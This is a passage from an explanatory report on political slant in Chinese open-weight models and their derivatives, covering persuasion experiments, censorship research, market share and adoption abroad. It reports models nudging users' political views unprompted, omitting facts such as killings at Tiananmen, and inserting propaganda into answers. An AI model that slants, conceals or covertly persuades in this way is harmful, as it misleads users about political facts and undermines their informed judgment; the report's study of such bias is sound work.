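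All three cases rest on small tests, generally with three attempts at each question. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works to counter foreign influence, funded the study of Abeja and NurAI. The cases are good evidence that slant can survive adaptation, but they can't show how often it does in the many other models built on Qwen.

### Whether slant changes users' beliefs

Conversations with a model can change political opinions, usually by a few points. In a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude, Llama or GPT-4. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, but they leaned towards the Democrat. After five exchanges, the Democrat's lead among participants had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

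Models can shift people's political views more when they are told to persuade. In a 2025 study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

None of these experiments tested a Chinese model's answers about China. The effect could be larger on that subject, because a foreign user often knows less about Xinjiang than an American voter knows about Trump. It could also be smaller if users expect a Chinese model to be biased, although that expectation wouldn't help people who don't know which model they are using.

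The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people ask. If one conversation moved a person 4 points, but only one user in 50 had such a conversation, the average shift across all users would be 0.08 points. Someone who relies on a chatbot for most news could shift much more.

A model's omissions may matter more than its arguments, because users can dispute a claim about Tiananmen Square but can't question the omission of killings they have never heard of. This is likely to matter most in languages such as Luganda, whose speakers have few other chatbots to check against.

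### Whether market share decides which values win

The best argument that a model's default values matter, even when anyone can modify the model, is that people rarely look for information they are missing. In a study published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools to get around internet censorship. Free access alone had almost no effect on how much political news the students read. When the researchers also encouraged them to visit foreign news sites for a few months, the students kept reading and their beliefs changed substantially. If AI users behave the same way, the default answers of the most popular models will reach far more people than those of any corrected version.

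Companies have little reason to correct a model's political defaults. A business that retrains Qwen for customer support will test whether it handles refunds properly, not how it answers questions about Taiwan. Model answers posted online also become training text for later models, so a popular model could influence competitors that never used its weights.

If Chinese labs have distilled American models, as US officials allege, their own models have probably also picked up some American tendencies along with the skills. This may be another reason their answers to moral surveys look so American.

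The usual measures of market share also exaggerate Chinese models' political influence. Most tokens on OpenRouter go to AI agents, whose tasks, such as fixing software, rarely involve politics. ChatGPT is far more popular than DeepSeek among the general public, so an American chatbot could easily shape more political opinions than a Chinese model that processes several times as many tokens.

Open weights also let users change a model's defaults by retraining it, as Perplexity could with DeepSeek-R1 without asking anyone. A customer who dislikes Claude's refusal to criticise Xi can only try different instructions or another product. The defaults of a closed American model are therefore harder for outsiders to change than those of an open Chinese one.

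Open weights make it easier for a country to have AI models with its own values, but in practice those values are chosen by whoever has the money and skill to retrain a model, and that may be a government with its own reasons to limit criticism. Sunflower's users have no more say over its values than they would over ChatGPT's.

Adopters outside China and the United States often care more about language and cost than about either country's politics. Singapore's digital minister has said Western models trained mainly in English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours. The head of a Nigerian start-up that builds on DeepSeek called Chinese models flexible and cheap, and said they help keep data under local control. Sunbird's chief executive expects large technology companies to ignore most Ugandan languages because they aren't profitable. For these users, the alternative to a slanted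 model may be one that works poorly in their language.

Zetrix advertises its chatbot, NurAI, as an alternative to Western and Chinese models, which it says often fail to reflect Islamic values. Yet it built NurAI on DeepSeek, which suggests it thought it could replace the values it disliked.

European views of Chinese models are mixed. In a 2025 survey cited by Colville and colleagues, 87 percent of 292 European AI users said they would be willing to use them. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on questions about Estonian security and warned that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers", as CEPA reported. Both positions can be reasonable, because Qwen poses little political risk when a company uses it to sort invoices and a good deal more when a school uses it to teach history.
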